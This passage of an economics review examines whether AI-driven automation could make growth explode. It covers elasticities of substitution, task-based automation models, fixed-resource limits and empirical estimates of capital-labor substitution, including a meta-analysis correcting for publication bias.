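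Prettner's model also splits capital in two. Traditional capital is an imperfect substitute for labor, while automation capital is a perfect one. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, object that savers will hold whichever kind pays more, so the two must earn the same return. They argue that Prettner's failure to impose this invalidates his main results. Requiring equal returns determines how saving divides between the two kinds, which affects the model's numerical results. Endless growth remains possible, however, if the production function has an elasticity of one between traditional capital and work. Savers would eventually hold the two kinds in a fixed proportion, and output would grow in step with their total, provided that saving covers depreciation and labor growth.

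### Inputs that nobody can produce

Land differs from both kinds of capital because saving cannot add to it. Solow's model excludes such inputs by assuming constant returns to capital and labor. Growiec and Prettner mention energy supply, the electric grid and cooling as possible limits on AI, but assume that investment keeps them from holding back growth.

Suppose that output requires a resource R in fixed supply and that σ_R, the elasticity between R and everything else combined, is below one. The resource starts with a share r₀ of income. However abundant capital and labor become, output can then rise at most by a factor of

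$$r_0^{\,\sigma_R/(\sigma_R-1)}$$

If a fixed resource initially receives 5 percent of income, output can grow at most about twofold when σ_R is 0.2, 20-fold when it is 0.5 and 160,000-fold when it is 0.8. Growth ends when output reaches this limit, whereas a shortage of ordinary capital would only hold growth to a constant rate. At the limit, the resource's owners would receive nearly all income, as the share rule implies for a gross complement that does not grow.

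A 20-fold limit would still allow 15 years of growth at 20 percent a year. A fixed resource is therefore a better argument against unlimited growth than against a few decades of explosive growth, unless σ_R is very low.

At σ_R = 1, growth settles at a constant rate as long as information capital keeps improving. Growth can accelerate without end only if σ_R is above one, the same threshold as for labor.

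This is a problem for Nordhaus's two-input model, which combines land and energy with labor. An estimate of σ for that bundle could be above one today because computers are mostly replacing clerks. As computers replaced labor, land and energy would make up more of the bundle's cost. If computers cannot easily replace those, the bundle's elasticity would fall below one and the acceleration would stop.

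Nordhaus answers the resource objection in the 2017 draft, though he adds that the issues are too deep for the paper to treat adequately. He thinks resource use per unit of output can in theory keep falling, perhaps as fast as output grows. His example is the energy computers use. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, or 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer at the time of the draft drew about 75 watts and performed ten trillion operations per second. Energy use per operation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion, which Nordhaus rounds up to ten trillion.

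In the model, this kind of progress makes each unit of the resource count as more units. If the resource's productivity rises at a constant rate e, the limit on output also rises at e, and long-run growth equals e. Nordhaus's reply therefore answers the claim that a fixed resource must stop growth. But for growth to keep accelerating, e itself would have to keep rising with it.

The computing example is also weaker support than it looks, because it covers only computation, while most energy goes to things like heat, transport and materials. The seven-trillion-fold gain over the roughly 70 years between the two machines amounts to about 50 percent a year, which would be a very high value of e for a whole economy. But miniaturization cannot reduce the minimum energy needed for other tasks, such as melting a ton of steel.

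Even in computing, energy use per unit of output can rise while energy per operation falls, because when σ is above one the economy uses more and more computation for each unit of output. At σ = 1.25, effective capital rises 32-fold relative to output as capital's share goes from 40 to 80 percent, and about 33,000-fold if the share starts at 10 percent. If effective capital stands for operations, energy per operation would have to fall by the same factor to keep computing's energy use per unit of output from rising. Past reductions in energy per operation have been far larger than that. It is uncertain whether they can continue for another century, since conventional computers must use some minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information.

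### What an estimate has to specify

In another possible nesting, information capital combines first with ordinary capital, as software does with a factory's machines, and the bundle then combines with labor. Whether growth per person continues then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the bundle and labor, however well software replaces machines.

The table shows the long-run path of output per person when the same finding, an elasticity of 1.5, applies inside different bundles. A keeps rising, while ordinary capital and the use of the resource do not improve.

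| Inputs in the bundle (σ = 1.5) | Input outside it | Outer elasticity below one | Outer elasticity of one | Outer elasticity above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information capital and labor | Ordinary capital | Constant growth | Acceleration | Acceleration |
| Information and ordinary capital | Labor | Growth stops | Constant growth | Acceleration |
| Information capital, ordinary capital and labor | Fixed resource | Growth stops | Constant growth | Acceleration |

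A study that reports 1.5 for "computers and other inputs" could belong in any of these rows. An estimate is usable as evidence on explosive growth only if we know which inputs are in the bundle and which are outside it, and if we also have an estimate of the outer elasticity. The large literature on all capital and labor supplies the outer elasticity for the second row. The first row requires the elasticity between work and ordinary capital, which can be estimated only by separating information capital from other capital, and far fewer studies do this.

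## How growth can speed up with an elasticity below one

In the models so far, machines become cheaper or better, but the formula that combines them with labor stays the same. Automation changes the formula by letting machines do work that used to require people. Economists represent this with task models, in which output combines many tasks, each done by people or machines. In such a model, growth can accelerate even if the tasks are gross complements.

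### From Zeira's model to complementary tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early task model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues present, the elasticity between tasks is one. A unit of labor does one unit of any task, and once firms automate a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. If firms have automated a share α of tasks, production becomes Y = AK^α L^(1−α). When A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run. At g = 1 percent, increasing α from one third to two thirds raises that growth rate from 1.5 to 3 percent a year.

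Zeira's model therefore predicts that growth and capital's share both rise as automation proceeds. Aghion and colleagues object that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, although automation never stopped. One explanation, which they credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that inventors create new tasks for people as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues explore another, in which the list of tasks is fixed and the tasks are gross complements. Write σ_T for the elasticity between tasks and X_i for the amount of task i, with tasks numbered continuously from zero to one:

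$$Y = \left[\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_T-1}{\sigma_T} < 0$$

Suppose that machines do a fraction β of the tasks. Each of those tasks gets K/β units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labor. Substituting these amounts gives

$$Y = \left[\left(\beta^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma_T}}K\right)^{\rho} + \left((1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma_T}}L\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

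This is a CES function of capital and labor again, but now automation changes the productivity of both. A rise in β makes labor more productive, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks, and capital less productive, because the same machines cover more tasks.

The ratio of capital's share to labor's share is

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/\sigma_T}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma_T)/\sigma_T}$$

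Automation raises this ratio and capital accumulation lowers it, so the two can offset each other.

### Why steady automation gives steady growth

Suppose that each year firms automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. Then 1 − β shrinks at rate θ, and effective labor per worker grows at θ/(1 − σ_T). Capital's productivity term hardly changes once β is close to one. From then on, the economy behaves like a standard growth model in which workers become more productive at a constant rate, and output per worker grows at

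$$g = \frac{\theta}{1-\sigma_T}$$

At σ_T = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent. Capital's share of income tends to (K/Y)^ρ if one unit of capital doing every task would produce one unit of output a year. With constant labor, saving of 21 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital settles at three times annual output and earns one third of income. The fraction of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero, but they still earn two thirds of income because their tasks are essential and hard to speed up.

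Jones and Tonetti (2026) provide data to compare with this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. In private business as a whole, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year from 1950 to 2023. With their σ_T of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, compared with the 2.3 percent growth in labor-augmenting productivity that they calculate from output and factor shares.

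Growth is steady only if automation is not too fast. In the example, effective labor has to grow more slowly than 16 percent a year (saving minus depreciation), so θ must stay below 8 percent. If automation is faster than that, capital becomes the scarce input, its share tends to 100 percent, and output grows at 16 percent a year.

The result also requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If existing machines improve too, growth is steady only when their improvement lowers capital's share exactly as fast as automation raises it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks are complements or weak substitutes, automation has the larger effect and capital's share rises.

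In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let general technology improve by 2 percent a year and choose the pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then rises faster and faster for 150 years. With constant factor shares, output growth equals g_A + βg_K, where g_A is general progress and g_K is the growth of capital. If output and capital grew together, both would grow at g_A/(1 − β), which rises with β. A stable capital share is therefore weaker evidence against a coming acceleration than it would be in Nordhaus's model, where the share has to rise before growth accelerates.

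### When machines do every task

Once machines do everything, each task gets the same amount of capital and output is Y = K, or Y = AK with general technology included. The elasticity between tasks drops out of the formula because it measures how much output is reduced when some tasks grow faster than others, and doubling the number of machines can now double the output of every task.

Growth then equals g_A + sA − δ, where s is the saving rate. Growth accelerates as long as A keeps rising, as in the final stage of Nordhaus's model with σ above one. Growiec and Prettner describe full automation as the point at which people and machines switch from complements to substitutes.

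The elasticity between tasks matters again if machines improve unevenly. Let a_i be the productivity of machines at task i. Output is still proportional to capital, but the factor of proportionality is

$$A = \left[\int_0^1 a_i^{\,\sigma_T-1}\,di\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma_T}}$$

If all machines start equally productive and half of them become infinitely productive, A rises fourfold at σ_T = 0.5 and then stops. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and faces thermodynamic limits. Full automation therefore leads to endless acceleration only if machines also keep improving at the tasks where progress is hardest.

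### Three different elasticities

People who call AI a substitute for labor and people who call capital and labor complements are often talking about different elasticities. In the bookkeeping office, software that enters figures from receipts can fully replace a clerk at that task, so the elasticity between machine and person *within the task* is infinite. But faster data entry does not replace a meeting with a client, so the elasticity *between tasks* is low. The elasticity between total capital and total labor, which economists estimate from national data, combines both.

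In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and σ_T is 0.3. If the division of tasks is fixed, the elasticity between total capital and total labor is also 0.3. But when machines become cheaper, firms automate more tasks, which raises it. For a small change in prices, the model implies

$$\sigma_{KL} = \sigma_T + \frac{\omega_K+\omega_L}{\kappa}$$

Here ω_K and ω_L are the weights of the tasks on the verge of automation in total capital and total labor, and κ measures how quickly the machines' advantage over people falls from one task to the next. If this advantage falls steeply, cheaper machines take over few additional tasks, and σ_KL stays close to σ_T.

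Jones and Tonetti infer from this that any estimate of σ_KL is an upper bound on σ_T, and they cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 to support setting σ_T to 0.3. But with the parameters they use to simulate the future, the second term is about 0.69 at today's level of automation, so σ_KL is almost exactly one. The model fits the estimates they cite only if those estimates mostly reflect substitution with a fixed division of tasks. That is plausible for data over a few years but less so for data over several decades.

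A national estimate below one therefore does not rule out explosive growth. As long as the estimate applies, it rules out Nordhaus's mechanism, in which better machines are enough to cause explosive growth, but automation can still make growth accelerate. An estimate made while people did most of the work is also weak evidence about an economy where machines do nearly all of it.

### What partial automation can achieve

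Suppose that people do every task and that tasks with a share s of total cost then become free. If everyone else keeps working as before, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ_T/(1−σ_T)), the same limit as for abundant information capital in Nordhaus's model. The people who did the free tasks can also move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). Together, output per worker rises by

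$$(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma_T}}$$

| Cost share of free tasks | σ_T = 0 | σ_T = 0.3 | σ_T = 0.5 | σ_T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | 10¹⁰-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold | 10²⁰-fold |

These are upper limits, since real machines cost something and displaced workers may be bad at the remaining jobs. They still allow a period of explosive growth. A decade of growth at 30 percent a year multiplies output about 14-fold. That would require making 93 percent of tasks free within the decade at σ_T = 0, 73 percent at 0.5 and 23 percent at 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu list such a surge, which may be temporary, as one of three routes to explosive growth.

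Jones and Tonetti calculate much smaller gains because they assume that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. In their calculation, AI does half of all human work, worth about a third of GDP, at no cost. At σ_T = 0.3, their formula gives a short-run gain of about 19 percent. If the displaced workers instead took up the remaining tasks and did them as well as the workers already there, the same model would give a gain of 48 percent. If saving then restored the original ratio of capital to output, output would be 2.7 times its starting level.

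The choice of σ_T matters less for software. It makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so by Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited free software would raise output by about 1 percent if σ_T is 0.3 and 2 percent if σ_T is 0.5.

### Labor that investment can produce

In most growth models, labor is the input that saving cannot increase. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI removes this restriction, since buying more chips adds more AI workers. In their simplest model, output is Y = AL^0.7 K^0.3, where L counts people and AI workers together and K is ordinary capital. An AI worker costs c to build. People save a fraction s of output and divide it between AI workers and ordinary capital.

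In steady growth, each stock equals the yearly investment in it divided by g + δ. Putting both stocks into the production function cancels output from the equation, because doubling both inputs doubles output. The best division puts 70 percent of investment into AI workers, which gives

$$g = 0.54\,s\,A\,c^{-0.7} - \delta$$

Growth is constant as long as A and c are constant. Using figures for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 times s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000.

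They put the actual cost at about $15,000 too. This figure combines the price of AI hardware with a rough estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes AI software will be as efficient as the brain. At twice the cost, growth would be about 18 percent instead of 30, ignoring depreciation. But the calculation holds hardware prices constant, and growth would keep rising if c kept falling.

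The model also assumes an elasticity of one between work and ordinary capital, which rules out the bottleneck in buildings and ordinary machines described earlier.

### Feedback through ideas

If AI workers can also do research, higher output speeds up technological progress. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research spending is permanently 1 percent higher. Suppose output is Y = AK^η, where A is technology and K now includes everything that investment can produce, including AI workers. If output, capital and research spending all grow at rate g, technology grows at rg and output grows at (r + η)g. Growth can be steady only if r + η equals one. If the sum is above one, growth is hyperbolic and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

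Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32 for r, based on research on how much harder new ideas are becoming to find. Growth is then hyperbolic if η is above 0.68. If doubling all inputs doubles output, full automation would raise η to one, well above that threshold.

The same condition explains why automating research alone may not be enough. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do all research but only people make goods, so η is zero and r must exceed one. Each discovery must then make the next one easier, but the evidence they cite suggests that innovation is getting harder. An AI could help if ideas are hard to find because researchers have so much to learn first, but it would face the same shortage as people if the easy discoveries have been used up.

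If σ_T equals one, growth can be hyperbolic without full automation. If r is 0.32 for fully automated research, automating 76 percent of the tasks in both research and production would be enough, since 0.76 × 1.32 is just above one. If σ_T is below one, no fixed share below 100 percent is enough, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit both output and research.

Aghion and colleagues apply this to an AI that improves only at cognitive tasks. Its intelligence could become unlimited while output rose only modestly, because production also needs physical work. Output would become unlimited only if the AI's research also raised productivity at physical tasks.

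### The weak-links argument

Jones and Tonetti model the automation of both goods production and research but still find that growth accelerates slowly. They call the tasks people still do "weak links" because, when tasks are complements, the scarcest ones limit output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

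Some of the evidence for this is historical. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity (output growth not explained by growth in inputs) would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

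These estimates depend heavily on the AI tool's judgments about past automation. If automation actually proceeded half as fast as the tool judged, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. At σ_T = 0.5, the calculation attributes 134 percent of productivity growth to automation, which would mean that other changes reduced productivity.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, relays the point that earlier automation did not speed up American growth. Electricity, the combustion engine and the transistor all automated tasks, some of them in research, but income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. This is good evidence that partial automation need not speed up growth, but weaker evidence about AI that could do everything, since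 none of the earlier technologies came close to that.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it is more an illustration of fast automation than a forecast.

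The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually do all of them, capital's share reaches 100 percent and growth explodes.
- If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 37 percent. Growth then explodes only if the combined feedback from capital and ideas is strong enough.

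In the simulation based on private business, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from data for that period which case the economy was heading for.

For the third case, Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a single number, Φ, and growth explodes if it is above one. They approximate it as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \theta/(1-\sigma_T)}{3\%}$$

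where 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement of people and 3 percent is initial growth in total output. With θ at 1.7 percent and σ_T at 0.3, Φ is about one. Their full calculation gives 0.95, which means that growth does not explode but rises over a very long time to 19 percent a year.

This result is sensitive to σ_T. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other calibrated growth models set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. At 0.5, the approximation gives a Φ of 1.3, so growth would eventually explode. In the simplified equation that Jones and Tonetti use for timing, an economy that starts at 2 percent growth with this Φ would still take about 170 years to reach infinite output.

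The pace of automation affects the date more. Raising θ to 4 percent, as in the computer industry, brings Φ to about two even at σ_T = 0.3. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to differing views of weak links. But part of the disagreement is about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. An estimate of σ_T cannot settle that disagreement, because it does not measure how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

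## Estimates for all capital and labor

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus proposes several tests for an approaching singularity. The first is whether the elasticity of substitution between labor and all capital, including buildings and ordinary machines, exceeds one. He calls the result ambiguous because the estimates he reviews, like his own, fall on both sides of one.

Much of the disagreement among estimates is due to the difficulty of separating the effect of prices on firms' use of capital and labor from the effect of technology, which changes at the same time.

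### Methods of estimation

Firms that have a CES production function and minimize their costs choose inputs so that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

An economist with data for many years, industries or countries can regress the log of the input ratio on the log of the price ratio, and the slope is an estimate of σ. If the dependent variable is instead the log of the ratio of capital's share to labor's share, the slope estimates σ − 1.

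Many studies look at one input at a time. They use the first-order conditions, which state that firms hire each input until its marginal product equals its price:

$$\ln\frac{Y}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln w + (1-\sigma)\ln B$$
$$\ln\frac{Y}{K} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln r + (1-\sigma)\ln A$$

Wages are easy to observe, but most firms own their capital, so economists have to calculate its rental price from equipment prices, interest rates and depreciation.

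Other studies estimate the production function itself, sometimes together with the first-order conditions. Still others measure how easily individual plants substitute capital for labor, then use the results to calculate the elasticity for a whole industry.

### The identification problem

Nobody can observe A and B, the productivity levels of capital and labor. If A/B changes over time in step with prices and the regression omits it, the estimate of σ will include the effect of A/B.

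Suppose that capital per worker grows 2 percent a year and the ratio of capital's share to labor's share rises 0.5 percent a year. If A and B grow at the same rate, the share rule gives an exponent of 0.25 and a σ of 1.33. But if labor's productivity grows 2.5 percent a year faster than capital's, effective capital falls 0.5 percent a year relative to effective labor, and a σ of 0.5 fits the same data exactly. Output data cannot distinguish between these cases, because output growth depends only on a weighted average of the growth rates of A and B.

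As Oberfield and Raval summarize it, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodríguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot by themselves identify σ. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), Grossman and Oberfield compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities when supply and demand are both shifting. To estimate σ, an economist needs either a price change whose cause is unrelated to technology or an assumption about how A/B moves.

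### One data set, two answers

Nordhaus's own regressions show how much that assumption matters. He uses official data on the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2014 to relate the ratio of factor shares to the ratio of capital to labor. He assumes that A/B is constant in one version and adds a time trend in the other, so that A/B can change at a constant rate. He also runs each version with a correction for errors that persist from one year to the next.

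| Period | No trend | With trend | No trend, corrected | With trend, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 0.85 |

Every estimate with a trend is below one. Without a trend, the estimates for the whole period and for the years after 1965 are above one. The standard errors give no basis for choosing between the two versions. For the whole period, the uncorrected estimate without a trend is 3.5 standard errors above one, and the uncorrected estimate with a trend is 3.7 standard errors below one. With the correction, neither estimate differs significantly from one.

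The two versions explain the same rise in capital's share differently. In the second version, labor's productivity must outgrow capital's by roughly 1.14 times the growth rate of capital per hour. If capital per hour grew 3 percent a year, the gap would be about 3.4 percentage points a year. Capital would have grown slightly too slowly to keep up with labor's rising productivity, and its share would have risen because it was becoming relatively scarce. In the first version, which has no trend, capital's share rose because capital was becoming abundant. More or better capital would raise the share further only in the first version.

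A linear trend is an assumption, and Grossman and Oberfield point out that nobody can test it without already knowing σ. They add that the trend may absorb all the slow movement in prices and inputs, so that the estimate reflects only how firms respond to temporary changes. A bookkeeping office can do little about a one-year rise in wages, but it can reorganize completely over twenty years. Estimates with a trend may therefore be too low for questions about growth. But this cannot explain every low estimate. Grossman and Oberfield cite work by Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick that uses only slow-moving price changes and still finds an elasticity of about 0.4 within industries.

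Some economists think better statistical methods can recover both σ and the bias of technology. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* tested this on simulated data, where the true values are known. Estimating the production function and the first-order conditions jointly worked better than estimating a single equation, especially when the data were normalized, meaning that every variable was measured relative to a base period. But *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a normalized system of this kind to Canadian data and could not identify either σ or the bias. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) also show that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimate of σ.

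### Evidence from comparing countries

Older studies had already disagreed. According to Nordhaus, the 1961 article that introduced the CES function found elasticities generally below one, while Ernst Berndt, who compared alternative estimators in 1976, got values clustering around 1.2. Chirinko concluded in a 2008 survey that the weight of the evidence favored a value below one.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reopened the question in 2014 by comparing long-run trends across countries. Labor's share of income had fallen in most of them since the 1970s, and investment goods had become cheaper relative to consumption goods. *Trends in Factor Shares* reports that labor's share fell more in countries and industries where investment prices fell more, which implies a σ of 1.25. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the global decline in labor's share to cheaper investment goods.

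The first-order condition for capital implies that capital's share rises by about σ − 1 percent when the rental price falls by one percent. If capital's share starts at 36 percent and the prices of investment goods and capital rental both fall by 25 percent, capital's share rises to 38.7 percent at σ = 1.25. This 2.7-point rise is roughly half the size of the fall in labor's share between 1975 and 2012, which was about five percentage points. At σ = 0.97, capital's share would fall to 35.7 percent. The estimate of σ thus depends on differences of a few percentage points between countries, over decades in which much else affected factor shares.

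Glover and Short (2019) object in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* that investment prices are a poor proxy for rental prices, because the rental price also includes the interest the owner could have earned elsewhere. When investment goods become cheaper, households raise their consumption gradually, and interest rates are high while consumption grows quickly. The rental price therefore falls later than the investment price. If the data begin late in this process, investment prices are nearly flat while labor's share is still falling, and a regression on investment prices alone attributes a large change in shares to a tiny change in prices.

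Glover and Short add consumption growth to the regression and get an average σ of 0.973 in their main specification. Most of their estimates are slightly below one, but not statistically distinguishable from it.

Their correction does not explain the whole gap, however. By their own analysis, leaving out consumption growth pushes an estimate further from one, upward if the true value is above one and downward if it is below, so it could turn 1.05 into 1.25 but not 0.97 into 1.25. In their main sample of countries, the estimate is below one even without the correction. The choice of countries and data must therefore matter too, and Grossman and Oberfield confirm that Karabarbounis and Neiman's result is sensitive to that choice.

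Grossman and Oberfield also think that both studies may overestimate σ because neither controls for workers' skills. If cheaper capital leads more people to get an education, and skilled workers complement capital, capital's share rises for a reason other than direct substitution, which inflates the estimate of σ in a simple regression. Both studies still need an assumption about the bias of technology, so comparing countries does not remove the identification problem.

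### Why capital's share can rise when σ is below one

In Nordhaus's regressions with a trend, capital's share rises even though σ is below one, because labor's productivity grows fast enough. A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes Robert Lawrence's version of this argument for the United States, that recent productivity growth has favored labor so strongly that effective capital has become scarcer. A second World Economic Forum article reports on a study in which labor's share falls even though elasticities are below one in both manufacturing and services. The study attributes this to faster labor-augmenting progress in manufacturing.

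Part of the change may have nothing to do with production. Nordhaus counts all income other than labor compensation as capital income, and notes that housing and measurement problems may account for a substantial part of its rise. This measure also includes profits from market power. If firms raise their markups (the gap between price and cost) while capital per worker is growing, the extra profit will cause a regression without a trend to overstate how easily capital substitutes for labor. Alonso-Carrera, Freire-Serén and Raurich (2025), in *Sectoral markups, factor substitution and factor-augmenting technical progress*, find that markups have risen since 1980 in both manufacturing and services. Their estimates of σ vary significantly depending on whether they assume perfect competition.

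Capital as a whole may not have become cheaper. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* (Eden and Gaggl, 2019) shows that the price of the capital stock relative to output has stayed roughly constant since the 1970s, both worldwide and in the United States. Investment prices fell more because goods that wear out quickly, such as computers, make up a larger share of investment than of the capital stock. In the United States, the rental price of capital fell relative to wages, but only because wages rose faster.

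Economists have several explanations for the decline in labor's share that are consistent with an elasticity of one or less, so the decline is weak evidence on σ.

### Building up from plants

Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* avoids the identification problem by using wage differences between places. A plant in an expensive city pays more for labor than a similar plant elsewhere, often for reasons unrelated to its technology. Raval's related work uses wage differences that arise from local amenities that attract workers and from the local effects of nationwide changes in other industries. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Raval finds long-run elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual manufacturing plants.

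The elasticity for an industry is higher. When wages rise, each plant replaces some labor with capital, and customers also move to plants that use little labor and so have smaller cost increases. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's method, the industry's elasticity is

$$\sigma_{\text{industry}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the elasticity of demand for a single plant's product and χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It equals the variance of capital's share of cost across plants, divided by s_K(1 − s_K), where s_K is the industry's average share.

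Suppose capital accounts for 20 percent of cost in half of the plants and 40 percent in the other half, weighted by size. The variance of capital's share is 0.01, and χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. With a plant elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 4, the industry's elasticity is 0.57, compared with 0.4 if all plants had the same capital share.

For US manufacturing, Nordhaus reports an estimate of 0.7 from the 2014 version of the study, and Grossman and Oberfield give estimates mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 across different models. The range is narrow because capital's share does not vary much between US plants.

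This is probably the best-identified evidence for a value below one, but it covers only manufacturing and measures only how firms choose among existing technologies. If decades of high wages led inventors to develop new ways of replacing labor, comparing plants in the same country would miss most of the effect, because plants everywhere could adopt the new technology.

### The meta-analysis

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies, along with 71 characteristics of how researchers obtained them. About three quarters of the estimates are between zero and one, 21 percent are above one and 4 percent are negative. The mean is 0.9 when each study gets equal weight, close enough to one to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. The paper argues that the true mean is much lower, and reaches 0.3 in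 three steps.

The first step, a correction for publication bias, lowers the mean to 0.5. Suppose that σ is really 0.5 and that imprecise methods produce estimates anywhere from −0.3 to 1.3. A researcher who gets −0.3, which is impossible, tries another specification, but one who gets 1.3 sees nothing wrong and publishes it. Published estimates that are imprecise will then be too high on average, while precise ones will be about right.

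To measure selective reporting, Gechert and colleagues regress the estimates on their standard errors. The intercept, which is the predicted estimate for a study with no sampling error, is 0.49. Four other, more elaborate methods give values between 0.43 and 0.55. Gechert and colleagues also find direct signs of selection, counting 30 estimates just above the conventional threshold for statistical significance and 9 just below it. Weaker evidence, from about a dozen estimates at most, suggests that researchers prefer to report results consistent with an elasticity of one.

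The pattern could also arise without publication bias if methods that capture long-run substitution produce estimates that are both higher and less precise. Gechert and colleagues test for this in two ways. When they use only the part of the standard error that reflects sample size, the corrected mean falls to 0.28. When they allow the relationship to differ between kinds of study, including short-run ones, it stays between 0.51 and 0.61. The first step therefore holds up well, although the exact number depends on the method.

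The other two steps are choices of method. One is to use differences between industries instead of countries, which lowers the estimate by about 0.2. The other is to use the first-order condition for capital. Studies that use only the condition for labor get estimates about 0.3 higher.

An example helps explain both choices. Suppose workers in a rich country are five times as productive as workers in a poor one, and their wages and output are also five times as high. A regression of output per worker on wages will then have a slope of one, whatever σ is. The same happens over time when wages rise with labor's productivity. If progress mainly makes labor more productive, the condition for capital largely avoids this problem, because A hardly changes.

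But estimates from the condition for capital may be too low. Economists have to calculate rental prices, and random errors in the explanatory variable of a regression pull the slope toward zero. This could explain some of the gap between the two conditions. A meta-analysis cannot correct an error that all the studies share, and Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that they can fix only problems that at least one earlier study had solved.

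They also estimate what a hypothetical study would find if it followed best practice in every respect they coded. The estimate is again 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. If the study used country-level data, the estimate would be 0.5, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81.

Across the 121 studies in the meta-analysis, assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference to estimates of σ, and allowing for a constant rate of technical change lowers the estimate by only about 0.1. But in Nordhaus's regressions, adding a trend lowers it by about 0.4. The average effect across many data sets can be small even when the effect in one of them is large, so the meta-analysis does not show that the identification problem is unimportant.

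*GATE* (2025) cites another meta-analysis, by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which estimates the long-run elasticity for the aggregate economy at 0.45 to 0.87. Gechert and colleagues say they are the first in this literature to correct for publication bias, and that correction may explain part of the difference between the two meta-analyses' estimates.

In the two-input model, the limit on output growth depends heavily on how far σ is below one. If capital starts with 40 percent of income and becomes unlimited while labor stays the same, output can rise by at most 24 percent at σ = 0.3 and 67 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.9, the uncorrected mean, it could rise as much as 99-fold.

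### Changes over time

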